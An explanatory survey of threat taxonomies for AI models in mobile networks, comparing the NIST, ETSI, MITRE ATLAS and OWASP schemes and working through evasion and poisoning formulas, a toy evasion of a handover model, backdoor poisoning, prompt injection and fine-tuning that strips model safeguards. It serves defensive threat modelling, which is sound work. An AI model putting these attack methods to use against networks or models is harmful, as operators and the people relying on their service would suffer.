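# Threat taxonomies for AI systems in networks: attacks on data, models and deployment

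## Where is AI used in a network, and what is a threat taxonomy for?

A threat taxonomy is an ordered set of classes for the ways people can attack a system, with stated rules for sorting attacks into them. Security researchers have drawn up several for machine learning in general. Mobile networks need their own versions because operators and their suppliers are putting machine learning models inside the network to forecast load, flag faults, save energy and steer phones between cells. Someone who corrupts such a model can degrade a service that many people depend on.

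Most proposed AI solutions for running networks are still prototypes or have been tested only in simulated networks, according to *Research Challenges in Coupling Artificial Intelligence and Network Management* (François, Clemm and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the Internet Research Task Force. Traffic classifiers are an exception and have reached commercial products. A good part of the threat literature therefore concerns designs and standards that are not yet widely used.

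### The parts of a mobile network and the models in them

A mobile network has three parts. The first is the devices, which engineers call user equipment (UE) and which include phones, cars, sensors and anything else with a subscription. The second is the radio access network (RAN), made up of base stations that each cover one or more cells. The base stations connect to the third part, the core, a set of servers that checks who a subscriber is, tracks each phone's location and connects it to the internet. The operator's staff configure and repair all this through a separate management system. The 3rd Generation Partnership Project (3GPP), the global standards body for mobile networks, specifies how the parts communicate.

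In the core, AI is used mainly in the Network Data Analytics Function (NWDAF). *AgentxGCore* (2026) traces it from 3GPP's Release 15, where it supplied usage statistics, to Release 17, which gave it two inner functions. 3GPP's *Network Data Analytics Functional Description* defines these as a training function (MTLF), which trains models and offers them to others, and an analytics function (AnLF), which runs the models and provides statistics and predictions. *AI/ML in 3GPP 5G Advanced* (Taksande, Kiran and colleagues, 2025) describes how Release 19 uses them. Before this, the core's policy function would set the quality parameters for a data session, check whether the user's experience was good enough, and try again, repeatedly if necessary. Now the NWDAF can offer candidate settings along with the experience it predicts for each. It can also predict a signalling storm (a sudden flood of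 control messages) and identify the likely source.

The management system also uses analytics. According to *Security aspects of using AI/ML techniques in telecom sector* (2025), a report from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), management data analytics takes in performance measurements, alarms, configuration data and the NWDAF's output, and returns predictions, probable causes of faults and sometimes recommended actions. An error in one model's output can therefore cause errors in another model that uses it as input.

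Base stations run their own models. 3GPP's *38.300 v19.3.0* lists the purposes as energy saving, load balancing, mobility optimisation, network slicing (dividing one physical network into several virtual ones) and tuning coverage and capacity. 3GPP leaves the algorithms to the vendors. Some models are part of the radio link itself. *AI/ML Life-Cycle Management for Interoperable AI-Native RAN* (Huang, Fan Chiang and colleagues, 2025) covers a design, still being standardised, in which a neural network on the phone compresses a description of the radio channel and a matching neural network at the base station decompresses it. The two models may have been trained by different companies.

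A traditional base station comes from one vendor and has private internal interfaces. Five operators founded the O-RAN ALLIANCE in 2018 to change that. In the resulting design, described in *Adversarial Machine Learning Threat Analysis and Remediation in Open Radio Access Network* (Habler, Bitton and colleagues, 2022), the base station is split into radio, distributed and central units with open interfaces between them, and two RAN Intelligent Controllers (RICs) host control software. The non-real-time RIC runs applications called rApps, which handle work that can wait more than a second. The near-real-time RIC runs xApps, which work on a scale from about ten milliseconds to a second. In the usual arrangement, set out in *AI-Based KPI Prediction Methods in Future 6G Networks* (2026), the non-real-time RIC sends validated models and policies to the near-real-time RIC over the A1 interface.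 The xApps then run the models on measurements that the base station sends over the E2 interface.

A model is often trained in one place and used in another, which matters for security because the model has to be moved between them. 3GPP's management specification TS 28.105 (ETSI version, October 2025) sets out the options for the 3GPP functions. The O-RAN row follows Habler and colleagues, who warn that parts of that architecture were unsettled when they wrote.

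| Where the model serves | Where training can happen | Where the model runs |
|---|---|---|
| Core analytics (NWDAF) | Its training function, or the management system | Its analytics function |
| Management data analytics | Inside or outside the analytics function | The analytics function |
| Base station functions, handover among them | The management system, or the base station | The base station |
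| O-RAN control | Mostly one of the two RICs | Either RIC, or the central or distributed unit |

### A handover model from data to feedback

In a handover, the network moves a phone's connection from one cell to the next. If this happens too late, the old signal fades and the call drops. The phone may also bounce back to the old cell if the handover is too early or to the wrong cell, which engineers call ping-pong. A conventional base station follows a fixed rule, which is roughly to hand over once the neighbour's signal has been stronger by a set margin for a set time. A learned model can take more into account, such as where the phone seems to be heading. ETSI expects handovers to become more frequent as cells shrink and phones move around more, so better handover decisions would be useful.

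The data come first from phones, which measure the cells around them and report the results. Neighbouring stations can add the history of cells a phone has passed through, and the management system can add performance counters and records of lost radio links for training. The operator chooses which measurements to collect but has less control over their values, because customers own the phones and vendors wrote the stations' software. ETSI's telecom report offers some reassurance on privacy in the 3GPP design, where phone data carry temporary identifiers and stay within the 3GPP domain, out of third parties' reach. In O-RAN, however, Habler and colleagues point out that applications, which outside developers may have written, read telemetry and shared storage through programming interfaces.

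ETSI's text of the management specification describes training as a service with a consumer and a producer. The consumer, such as the operator, requests a certain kind of model and may propose data sources and state how accurate the model should be. The producer, which is the software function that trains the model, may use all, some or none of the proposed data and may add data from elsewhere. An operator can therefore request a handover model without deciding which data is used to train it.

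Who owns the producer depends on where training takes place. François and colleagues think a vendor's laboratory is more sensible, because a model has to see a broad range of conditions and some of those would break a live network. But laboratory networks are smaller and tidier than a customer's. A vendor can partly compensate by retraining the model on the customer's data, at extra cost, and then both companies have influenced what it has learnt.

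3GPP requires training, validation and testing before a base station may use a model. The producer first validates the model on a held-back share of the training data, and a testing function then tests it on separate data. A trial run in an emulated network is optional. ETSI's telecom report says operators may need a separate test bed because telecom networks are critical infrastructure. The consumer can request tests and choose among the available measures, but the testing function, which may belong to the vendor, produces the results.

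*AI/ML Management* (Al-Kanani and Yao, 2025), a presentation from the 3GPP group responsible, lists accuracy, precision, recall, a score that combines precision and recall, and three ways of averaging numerical error as performance measures. All of these summarise performance over a test set that no attacker chose. A handover model could do well on every measure and still fail on an input that an attacker has chosen, so a pass at this stage is weak evidence about security.

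A base station that trains its own model needs no delivery. Otherwise, someone has to load the finished model onto the station, which the operator can trigger and monitor. Some designs send models on to phones, and ETSI's telecom report compares the routes for doing this. The control plane, which carries signalling, has encryption and integrity protection that the operator manages, but a large model could crowd out the signalling. The user plane, which carries ordinary traffic, has room for a large model, but the operator may be unable to inspect it. In one example, an outside party sends phones a handover model under end-to-end encryption, and customers blame the operator when calls drop. A hybrid route sets up the keys over the control plane and sends the file over the user plane.

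Once the model is in place, the base station feeds it fresh measurements and acts on its output by ordering the phone to switch cells. The vendor's software does this from moment to moment, while the operator keeps some broad controls. ETSI's management specification lets the operator deactivate the model or set a range for its outputs. The range blocks absurd outputs but doesn't prevent a handover to a cell that is merely worse than the alternative.

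The phone and the new cell then report how well the connection worked, and those reports can be used in the next round of training. The consumer sets a performance threshold, and the producer may retrain the model when performance falls below it. Huang and colleagues distinguish a fast loop near the radio, which can switch to another model or fall back to a procedure without AI, from a slow loop in the management system, which handles retraining and replacement.

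Their simulation of compressed channel reports shows a monitoring problem that also applies to handover. They trained one model for small urban cells and another for large ones, then changed the simulated surroundings from small to large. Switching models improved the match between the reconstructed signal and the true one by about 10 percent, compared with keeping the old model. But the old model's score can also rise after the change, because the large-cell channel is simpler, so a monitor that waits for scores to fall would not detect the problem. Presumably it would also miss an attack that harmed a few phones without changing the average.

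### Assets, threats, attacks and risks

Security engineers use some everyday words in narrow senses, which the handover model can illustrate. Habler and colleagues take their terms from an ontology based on risk guidance by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

An asset is anything worth protecting: the model, its training data, and the service that depends on them. A vulnerability is a weakness that someone could exploit. Habler and colleagues define it in machine learning as the inherent possibility of systematically manipulating a model's input. That definition fits a handover model that relies on whatever phones report, but it seems too narrow for the rest of the life cycle. For example, a base station that loads a model file without checking where it came from has a weakness unrelated to the model's input.

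A threat is a potential violation of a security property, usually confidentiality (secrets stay secret), integrity (data and outputs stay correct) or availability (the service stays up). ETSI's telecom report describes a threat to the handover model: an attacker could make service worse in chosen cells by triggering handovers to poorer ones. In an attack, someone with the necessary access and knowledge uses a technique to exploit the vulnerability. Risk, in common usage, combines how likely an attack is with how much damage it would do. A real threat can therefore pose little risk, for example if the attacker would need to control hundreds of phones to worsen service on one street.

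Attacks on AI are also distinct from attacks that use AI. A criminal who has a language model write convincing emails to an operator's staff is using AI, but the target is a person, and the operator might own no models. Falsified signal reports that mislead a handover model are an attack on AI, even if the attacker worked them out by hand. Some attacks do both. In some that Habler and colleagues review, the attacker trains a stand-in model and uses it to craft inputs that fool the real one. These count as attacks on AI because the target is a model.

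François and colleagues distinguish the security of AI from two related topics. The first is the use of AI as a defence, such as a model that filters hostile traffic, though attacks on that model fall under the security of AI. The second is error without any attack, as when a model allocates a flow more bandwidth than the link can carry. The damage could look the same in the operator's logs as damage from an attack, which is one reason attacks on models may be hard to recognise.

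### What a taxonomy is for, and what makes one good

The first use of a taxonomy is to give people shared terms. A handover model may involve a vendor, an operator, an application developer and a testing laboratory, and they will not find a common vocabulary in published work. Habler and colleagues use "model corruption" for a category of threat that results from poisoning attacks. ETSI's telecom report, which borrows its classes from NIST, uses "poisoning" for both the attack and its result. Two companies that each worked from a different one of these documents could easily misunderstand each other's terms in a contract.

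A taxonomy also serves as a checklist for threat modelling, which means working out in advance how someone might attack a particular system. Without a list, reviewers tend to think of the attacks they read about most recently. With one, a reviewer can go through each step of the handover model's life cycle and check whether each class of attack could occur there. Habler and colleagues built a tool to do this systematically for O-RAN.

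Standards bodies also need the list of threats to justify each mandatory requirement, which 3GPP's specifications mark with the word "shall". For example, a standard might say that a base station shall refuse any model without a valid signature. The threat of tampering during delivery would justify that requirement, and a tester would know to simulate it. The O-RAN ALLIANCE keeps a threat catalogue partly to supply such justifications.

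Some taxonomies do these jobs better than others, largely because their sorting rules are clearer. Two people who classify the same attack separately should put it in the same category. Habler and colleagues state their rules openly, sorting attacks by the threat involved, the level of access to the model the attacker needs, and whether the attack compromises the training phase or the serving phase.

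The last rule is harder to apply to the handover model. Suppose a phone sends false signal reports. If the base station uses them for an immediate decision, the attack is evasion. If they end up in the data for the next retraining, it is poisoning. The phone does the same thing in both cases, and under 3GPP's principles the signalling procedures between base stations do not indicate whether data will serve as input or as feedback. Classifying the attack therefore requires finding out how the receiving side used the reports. If it used them for both purposes, the attack belongs in both classes.

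Coverage means that a taxonomy has a category for every plausible attack. Dividing attacks into those on training and those on serving is easy, but it leaves no obvious category for an attacker who swaps the handover model on its way to the base station, after training and before use. This gap matters more in networks than in many other settings because one company may train the model and another may run it.

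Finally, classes should overlap as little as possible, or people will count the same attack twice and argue over who must deal with it. Two classes in ETSI's telecom report overlap. The supply-chain class includes manipulation of training data, and the poisoning class is manipulation of training data that makes a model learn incorrectly, so a doctored dataset from an outside supplier fits both. This happens because the first class describes the route an attack takes and the second describes its effect on the model. Recording route and effect in separate columns would fix this case, but the table would be bigger and have many empty cells.

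## How do general taxonomies classify attacks on machine learning?

ETSI's telecom report borrows its classes from NIST. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) set out NIST's own taxonomy in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, published in March 2025 as NIST AI 100-2 E2025. The taxonomy covers attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of machine learning. It leaves out ordinary break-ins to the computers that host a model, because older cybersecurity taxonomies already include them. The list is selective, because Vassilev and colleagues counted more than 11,000 papers on the subject between 2021 and July 2024.

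### The NIST taxonomy

Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of the life cycle, and the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge.

AI systems can be divided into predictive AI, which assigns a label or a number to its input, and generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. A handover model that selects a cell is predictive. Many attacks work on both types, but some work only on generative systems, largely because a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel.

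The life cycle has only two stages here, training and deployment. During training, an attacker might control some of the data, the labels, the code or the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and the resulting attacks are all classed as poisoning. During deployment, an attacker can alter the model's inputs, or query the model to learn about it or its data.

NIST arranges its index of attacks mainly by the attacker's goal. An availability breakdown denies other people timely and reliable service. An integrity violation makes the model produce the outputs the attacker wants. A privacy compromise (most security engineers would say "confidentiality") leaks restricted information, including model parameters and personal data. For generative AI, NIST adds a further goal, misuse, in which the attacker gets around the owner's restrictions on the model's outputs.

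| Heading in the index | Predictive AI | Generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | Data poisoning, clean-label poisoning, model poisoning, energy-latency | Data poisoning, direct and indirect prompt injection |
| Integrity | Evasion, black-box evasion, targeted poisoning, backdoor poisoning, clean-label poisoning, clean-label backdoor, model poisoning | Data poisoning, targeted poisoning, backdoor poisoning, direct and indirect prompt injection, misaligned outputs |
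| Privacy | Model extraction, membership inference, property inference, reconstruction | Membership inference, training data attacks, data extraction, prompt extraction, leaks from user interactions, compromised connected resources, backdoor poisoning, direct and indirect prompt injection |
| Misuse | None | Direct prompt injection |
| Supply chain | Model poisoning | Model poisoning |

Data poisoning aimed at availability makes the model worse for everyone. Targeted poisoning changes the output for a few chosen inputs, and backdoor poisoning changes it for any input that contains a trigger. In a clean-label attack, the attacker can alter training examples but not their labels, which is realistic when someone else does the labelling. Energy-latency attacks use inputs that take unusual amounts of time or power to process.

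Among the privacy attacks, extraction copies the model, and reconstruction recovers the content of training records. Membership inference determines whether a given record was in the training data. Property inference reveals a property of the whole dataset, such as the share of records with a sensitive attribute. Prompt injection, which places instructions in text that a language model reads, appears under every goal in the generative column.

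In June 2025, NIST attached a notice to the report by Vassilev and colleagues about an error on the page that contains the predictive AI half of the index. Anyone copying identifiers from the index should therefore check for a newer version.

Vassilev and colleagues list six attacker capabilities for predictive systems. An attacker may control training data, live inputs, source code or the model itself, or may only have query access, which means sending inputs and seeing outputs. The sixth, the "label limit", is a restriction that marks attacks in which the attacker cannot control the labels. For generative systems, they add control of resources, such as web pages that the model will read. Most attacks need one or two of these capabilities. Backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that need control of both training data and live inputs, though an attacker with access to the source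 code can plant a backdoor through the code instead.

Taxonomies classify what an attacker knows separately from what the attacker can do, because someone may be able to read a model's parameters without being able to change them. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data and architecture. Few real attackers know this much, but researchers assume it to test defences against the worst case. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing and can at most query the model. A grey-box attacker falls between the two, for example knowing the architecture but not the parameters.

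Attackers with only black-box access can still be effective. According to Vassilev and colleagues, recent evasion methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. An attacker can also train a substitute model, develop an attack against it and use that attack on the real model. Extracting a model gives a black-box attacker more knowledge of it, so the attacker's knowledge category can change during a single campaign.

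### What changed from the 2023 edition

The previous edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2024), sorts attacks by the same five properties. It has 2023 in its report number but came out in January 2024. The 2025 edition adds the index with its identifiers, along with sections on real-world evasion and poisoning, AI agent security, and benchmarks. It also renames "abuse" to "misuse" and makes direct prompt injection part of a wider class of direct prompting attacks. Staff from the US AI Safety Institute and the UK AI Security Institute joined as authors for this edition.

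The most important change for networks is in how the taxonomy treats supply chains. The earlier edition began that section with deserialization vulnerabilities, in which a malicious model file runs an attacker's code when a computer unpacks it. The new edition drops that heading, and Vassilev and colleagues now count only supply-chain attacks that exploit statistical and data-based properties of machine learning, leaving the rest to ordinary software security. This makes the scope more consistent. But an operator that loads vendors' model files onto base stations faces both kinds of attack, and someone using the 2025 index as a checklist would miss the ordinary software attacks.

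### Evasion and poisoning as formulas

Vassilev and colleagues describe evasion and poisoning in words, as optimisation problems seen from the attacker's side. In the usual notation, evasion is:

$$\max_{\delta}\; L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert\delta\rVert_p\le\varepsilon$$

Here $x$ is the original input, such as a list of signal measurements from a phone, and $\delta$ is the attacker's change to it, with one number for each measurement. The trained model is $f_\theta$, whose parameters $\theta$ stay fixed, and the correct output is $y$. The loss $L$ measures how wrong the model's output is, and the attacker looks for the $\delta$ that maximises it. The size of the change, $\lVert\delta\rVert_p$, must not exceed a limit $\varepsilon$. The subscript $p$ determines how size is measured. With $p=0$ it is the number of altered entries, with $p=2$ it is the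 straight-line distance, and with $p=\infty$ it is the largest single alteration. An attacker who wants a particular wrong output replaces $y$ with that output and minimises the loss instead.

For example, suppose a toy handover model multiplies three measurements by the weights 0.5, −0.4 and 0.1, adds the results and orders a handover if the total is above zero. For one phone the total is −1.5, so the model doesn't order a handover. An attacker who can shift each measurement by up to 2 decibels ($p=\infty$, $\varepsilon=2$) raises the first and third and lowers the second. Each of these small changes raises the total. Together they add 2 × (0.5 + 0.4 + 0.1) = 2, which brings the total to 0.5, and the model orders a handover.

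For a neural network, the gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives the effect on the loss of a tiny change in each measurement. The fast gradient sign method moves every measurement by $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss, so the change is $\delta=\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L)$. Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps and pulls the total change back within $\varepsilon$ after each one. Computing the gradient directly requires white-box access, but a black-box attacker can estimate it from queries or compute it on a substitute model.

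The limit $\varepsilon$ makes most sense for images, where the change should be too small for a person to notice. Nobody looks at signal reports one by one, so in a network the limit has to represent something else, such as the range of plausible values or what the protocol allows. The measurements may also depend on one another. Vassilev and colleagues cite two studies of security data, including network traffic, in which methods designed for images produced infeasible inputs when applied directly. An attack's high success rate on a table of numbers is therefore weak evidence that anyone could carry it out over the air.

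Real attackers may use simpler methods. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study by Apruzzese and colleagues, who found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing page detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had made them by cropping, masking or blurring images. These still count as evasion because the class depends on what happens to the input and output, not on how sophisticated the attacker's method is.

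Poisoning is harder to write down, because the attacker has to anticipate the training:

$$\min_{D_p\in\mathcal{P}}\; A\big(\theta^{*}(D_p)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \theta^{*}(D_p)\in\arg\min_{\theta}\; L_{\text{train}}\big(D_c\cup D_p;\,\theta\big)$$

The right-hand side describes the victim's training. $D_c$ is the clean data and $D_p$ is the poisoned data. The $\arg\min$ means that training looks for the parameters $\theta$ with the lowest loss $L_{\text{train}}$ on the combined set $D_c\cup D_p$. The resulting parameters are $\theta^{*}(D_p)$. The left-hand side describes the attacker's choice of poisoned data. $\mathcal{P}$ contains the poisoned datasets the attacker can use, for instance those that make up no more than 1 percent of the records. $A$ is the attacker's loss, which is low when the trained model does what the attacker wants.

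Different choices of $A$ give the kinds of poisoning in the NIST index. In availability poisoning, $A$ falls as the model's errors on ordinary data rise. In targeted poisoning, $A$ measures how far the model is from giving the attacker's preferred answer on a few chosen inputs. For a backdoor, $A$ measures the same thing on all inputs with the trigger, usually with an extra term that keeps performance normal on everything else. Vassilev and colleagues say that monitoring accuracy measures like those in the 3GPP list usually reveals availability poisoning, but a backdoor can leave these measures almost unchanged because of the extra term.

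Solving the problem exactly would mean retraining the model for every candidate $D_p$, so attackers use simpler methods. They can optimise against a substitute model or give examples wrong labels (label flipping), although label flipping may require a large share of the data to degrade the whole model. Model poisoning avoids the inner problem because the attacker changes $\theta$ directly. In federated learning, where many parties send model updates to a server that combines them, a dishonest party can change it by sending a false update.

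There are few documented real cases of poisoning. In 2016, Twitter users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay within 24 hours. Spammers sent millions of emails to shift Gmail's filter, and someone submitted altered ransomware samples to the VirusTotal service so that it would misclassify that ransomware family. All three systems kept learning from what outsiders sent them. A handover model that a vendor retrains on reports from phones has the same weakness, although an attacker would have much less direct control over the training set.

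### Schemes built on other principles

A strict taxonomy has one kind of relation, as in forgery *is a* manipulation and manipulation *is a* threat. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Threat Ontology and definitions* (TS 104 050, 2025) aims to provide an ontology, which also records how members of different classes relate to one another, such as a threat agent enacting a threat or a threat exploiting a vulnerability. An ontology suits attacks with several steps. For example, an attacker may have to pose as an authorised party before corrupting data, which a simple tree of threats cannot easily express.

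ETSI's most useful idea for sorting attacks on models is that attackers force a model to do, learn or reveal the wrong things. "Do" covers evasion, "learn" covers poisoning and backdoors, and "reveal" covers the theft of models and training data. These three verbs are much easier to remember than NIST's index, and they cover nearly all of its half on predictive AI. Energy-latency attacks fit badly because the model may still give the right answer, but too slowly.

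ETSI also lists the actors around a deployed model: data owners, system or model providers, training data providers, consumers of the service, and outsiders. One person can have several roles. A phone customer, for instance, uses the handover service and supplies some of its training data.

The formal part of ETSI's ontology covers less than the title suggests. Most of the new relations ETSI defines concern AI as the attacker or the defender. For example, an AI threat agent is a kind of threat agent that can observe, react and learn. ETSI describes links between attacks on models only in prose, such as stealing a model to prepare an evasion attack.

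ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Problem Statement* (2025) classifies challenges more simply, first by life-cycle stage and then by whether they affect confidentiality, integrity or availability. It lists only integrity challenges for data acquisition and curation, but all three kinds for training and deployment. It also treats upgrades as a separate stage, whereas NIST uses only training and deployment.

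ATLAS, a public knowledge base from the US research organisation MITRE, classifies attacks by the steps of an attacker's campaign. It is modelled on ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of ordinary cyberattacks. A tactic is what the attacker wants to achieve at one step, and a technique is a way of achieving it. CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS* lists 16 tactics, 14 of them from ATT&CK. The other two are AI model access, which ranges from sending queries to accessing the parameters, and AI attack staging, which includes training a stand-in model, crafting an adversarial input and planting a backdoor.

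Someone attacking a handover model might read the vendor's documentation (reconnaissance in MITRE ATLAS), buy phones and subscriptions (resource development), train a stand-in model (attack staging) and then send false signal reports (impact). NIST's index would put all of this under one entry, black-box evasion. The ATLAS breakdown is more useful to a security team, which might notice the attacker at an earlier step. ATLAS also fits networks reasonably well, as it lists networks, mobile devices and edge devices as possible targets of initial access.

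ATLAS changes quickly. It had 66 techniques and 33 case studies in September 2025 (MITRE ATLAS, *Updates*, 2025) and about 101 and 57 in the May 2026 release, according to CyberDefenders. Cunningham and Dotter (2026) report in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that releases are now monthly and that a major part of the recent work concerned language models and agents. The drawback of monthly releases is that a standard or contract citing ATLAS has to specify the release. Each ATLAS technique has a maturity level, which records the strength of the evidence for it. "Feasible", for example, means that the technique has worked in a research or academic setting. NIST's index has no such field, and one would be valuable for networks, where many attacks exist only in simulation.

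The Open Web Application Security Project (OWASP), a volunteer organisation best known for its list of the worst weaknesses in websites, has a similar list for machine learning. The ten entries in its Machine Learning Security Top Ten, a draft from 2023, are data poisoning, model poisoning, model skewing, input manipulation, attacks on output integrity, model theft, model inversion, membership inference, attacks through the supply chain and attacks through transfer learning. The list mixes methods, such as data poisoning, with results, such as model theft, and routes, such as the supply chain. Unlike NIST's index, it includes output integrity attacks, in which the model works correctly but the attacker changes its answer on the way to whatever acts on it. This could easily matter in a network where one component runs the model and another carries out the decision.

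OWASP has a separate list for applications of language models. Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu (2025), in *Securing AI Systems*, find it clear and practical but say that it gives limited insight into attackers' capabilities. Their own guide, written for the Japan AI Safety Institute, starts from a diagram of an AI system with a training environment and an operation environment. They collected attacks from earlier frameworks and recent papers, located each one on the diagram, and grouped similar ones into eleven types:

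- model extraction
- gathering information about training data, which includes membership inference
- model poisoning
- data poisoning
- evasion
- energy-latency attacks
- prompt stealing
- prompt injection
- code injection, through a malicious model file
- adversarial fine-tuning, which retrains a model to remove its safeguards or leak its data
- Rowhammer, which flips bits in a memory chip by repeatedly accessing neighbouring cells

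The guide lists eleven impacts, such as model leakage and wasted computation, separately from the attacks, and has a table for looking up which attacks could have caused each impact. Kiribuchi and colleagues separated the two because they think NIST's classes overlap too much. For example, model poisoning has three identifiers in NIST's index, and indirect prompt injection and misaligned outputs describe the same attacks in terms of different goals.

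The criticism is fair, though some repetition is unavoidable in an index arranged by goal, since one technique can serve several goals. The real fault is that the identifiers are inconsistent. Clean-label poisoning keeps the same identifier under two goals, while model poisoning gets a new one each time. The Japanese guide has a similar problem on a smaller scale. It is supposed to classify attacks by technical method, but "model extraction" names a result. The guide therefore classifies stealing a model through queries as model extraction, but stealing it by flipping bits in memory as Rowhammer. NIST puts both under extraction.

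The lists also have gaps. Kiribuchi and colleagues found that NIST's index has no counterpart for code injection or adversarial fine-tuning, and that the version of ATLAS they used has none for property inference or Rowhammer. Their own diagram leaves out federated learning, which they say needs a dedicated analysis. This is a serious omission for anyone planning to train one model across many base stations, because most published model poisoning attacks target federated learning.

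### What is attacked, and when

Engineers often classify attacks by what the attacker targets (data, models or deployment) or by when the attack happens (at training or at inference, when the trained model is in use). In the table, "deployment" means the running installation, with its inputs, interfaces, software and hardware.

| Attack | What | When | How it could come through a supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
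| Data poisoning | Data | Training | A purchased dataset contains altered records |
| Model poisoning by a false federated update | Model | Training | Third-party training software alters the updates |
| Membership inference | Data | Inference | A third-party application queries the model for its developer |
| Model extraction | Model | Inference | A compromised chip leaks the parameters |
| Evasion | Deployment | Inference | A doctored library changes inputs before the model receives them |

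Attackers can target data or models either during training or afterwards, so the target alone does not show when an attack happens. A reviewer who took "attacks on data" to mean poisoning would check where the training records came from, but might not check what the trained model reveals about them.

Evasion is under deployment here because the attacker changes only the live input, not the model. It could also count as an attack on the model, since it makes the model give a wrong answer. Backdoors don't fit into a single row because the attacker plants them during training and triggers them at inference.

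A supplier could be the route for any of the five attacks in the table, as the last column shows. NIST's index lists "supply chain" alongside availability, integrity and privacy, as if it were another goal, and puts only model poisoning under it. Vassilev and colleagues discuss poisoned data in their section on supply chains, but the index gives no supply-chain identifier to a doctored dataset from a vendor. A separate column for the route would fix this overlap, as it would the one in ETSI's telecom report.

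That column would not help classify the timing of the earlier example, in which an attacker swaps the handover model on its way to the base station. Vassilev and colleagues define poisoning as an attack during the training stage, but they also define model poisoning as directly modifying a trained model. The swap fits only the second definition. Adding delivery as a third stage, between training and inference, would give this attack a clear place.

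## What can an attacker reach in a network?

NIST's attacker capabilities describe the access that an attack needs, such as control of training data or the ability to query the model, but not who has that access in a mobile network. A customer with a phone, a developer whose application runs on a controller and an engineer at the vendor could all attack the same handover model, but they would start with very different access.

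### Why attacks on public prediction services fit badly

Much of the research on black-box attacks assumes a service such as Google Cloud Vision. Anyone with an account can upload a picture and get back labels, each with a confidence score. An attacker can alter the picture slightly, upload it again and see whether the scores change. A customer can't query a handover model this way, because the base station assembles the model's input from several sources and the output goes to other software.

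*Adversarial Machine Learning for 5G Communications Security* (Sagduyu, Erpek and Shi, 2021) describes the obstacles for an attacker with a radio. The attacker can't record the input that the model receives, because signals reach two receivers over different paths and with different interference. The features may also differ, because the attacker's receiver is different hardware. The model's output stays inside the network, so the attacker has to infer it from what the network transmits next. The attacker also can't set the model's input, and can only add a transmission to the signals already in the air.

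An attack can still work under these conditions. In one example, a 5G network shares a frequency band with radar, and a model listens for the radar to decide whether the base station may transmit. Without querying that model, the attacker watches when transmissions succeed, trains another model to predict them, and jams at those moments. Jamming the short listening period instead takes less energy and is harder to notice.

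An attacker's reach also depends on where they are along the data's path. *Enhancing O-RAN Security* (2024) defines three threat models along this path for an xApp that assigns phones to cells. The phones' measurements pass through the serving cell to the RIC, where the xApp converts them into input matrices for its neural network. An attacker at the start of the path can falsify one phone's measurements, but the effect may not survive the later processing. An attacker near the end could alter the measurements of every phone in the area just before they enter the model.

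### Who can read, change and observe what

| Position | Can read | Can change | Can observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner of a phone | The phone's own measurements | Its traffic and movements, and its reports if the owner modifies its software | Which cell serves it, and how well |
| Someone who controls other people's phones | Whatever the malware can reach on each phone | Mostly traffic, in many places at once | The same as an owner, across many cells |
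| Developer of an xApp or rApp | Network data that the application's role allows | Its own output, and shared data if it may write there | The model's inputs and decisions, if shared storage holds both |
| Supplier | Whatever its product handles | The product, before delivery or in an update | Anything from nothing to every score |
| Insider | Training data, live data or source code, depending on the job | The same | Often both inputs and outputs |

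Habler and colleagues treat taking over a phone much like owning one, but the two probably differ in practice. An owner can take the phone apart and replace its software. Malware usually arrives as an app, which can generate traffic but has little control over the modem that measures the radio signal. Thousands of infected phones would therefore be better for flooding a network than for deceiving a handover model. The table of earlier O-RAN attacks in *Rogue Cell* (2025) is consistent with this, since phones cause a denial of service in several of the papers, while the evasion attacks come from xApps. *Rogue Cell* itself adds another attacker, an untrusted cell between the phones and the controller.

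A third-party application's access depends on its job. Habler and colleagues assume that a malicious developer controls only the application's container (an isolated software environment). If the application collects data, the developer gets raw data. If it hosts the trained model, the developer also gets the model's settings and scores.

Companies that supply the underlying container software or hardware have wider access. In the same analysis, they can read the training data and see the model's scores in every deployment. The analysis assumes for simplicity that one company supplies all the containers and one supplies all the hardware, so it overstates the reach of any single supplier in a mixed network. It is also inconsistent about companies that supply data or models. The summary table shows them with no more access than a phone, but the text more plausibly gives them full control of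 the training set and the model.

Insiders also differ in what they can reach. *AI/ML specific Threat Modeling in Mobile Networks* (Kumar, 2024), a master's thesis written with Nokia, sorts the people around a conventional closed base station into six groups. The developers of an AI feature control the model and its source code but not the data. The operator's staff and contractors control training data and live inputs and can watch the outputs, but they know little about the model. Only the maintenance team has every capability the thesis lists. Each group might have these capabilities collectively, but one employee would usually have fewer.

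In Kumar's table, outsiders can only tamper with source code, for example in an open-source library. But elsewhere the thesis describes an outsider who corrupts measurements before the base station collects them, a case that matters more for a report about phones.

### Atli's comparison of theory and practice

Buse Atli, an assistant professor at Linköping University, argued in April 2026 that standard theory assumes access that attackers on a radio network rarely have. An attacker outside the base station cannot query the model or see its scores, and can send only inputs that comply with the protocol, though an insider faces fewer limits.

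Each limit removes something that published attacks rely on. Many black-box methods need repeated queries to find out which changes help. Scores make that search much faster because they change slightly with every alteration, whereas a decision alone changes only when the input crosses a boundary. Protocol compliance rules out very fine adjustments, since phones report signal strength in fixed steps over a fixed range, but it still allows false reports with plausible values.

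Kumar had come to a similar view of closed base stations. The thesis considers 14 types of attack, mostly from NIST, on one example feature that reads phone measurements, and dismisses five. Two are evasion attacks that rely on the model's scores or decisions, which outsiders can't access. Kumar rules out data reconstruction because it needs active queries, and membership inference because outsiders see no outputs and insiders already have the data. Kumar also dismisses physical attacks as irrelevant to radio networks, which is hard to accept because Sagduyu and colleagues describe an attacker who does everything with a transmitter.

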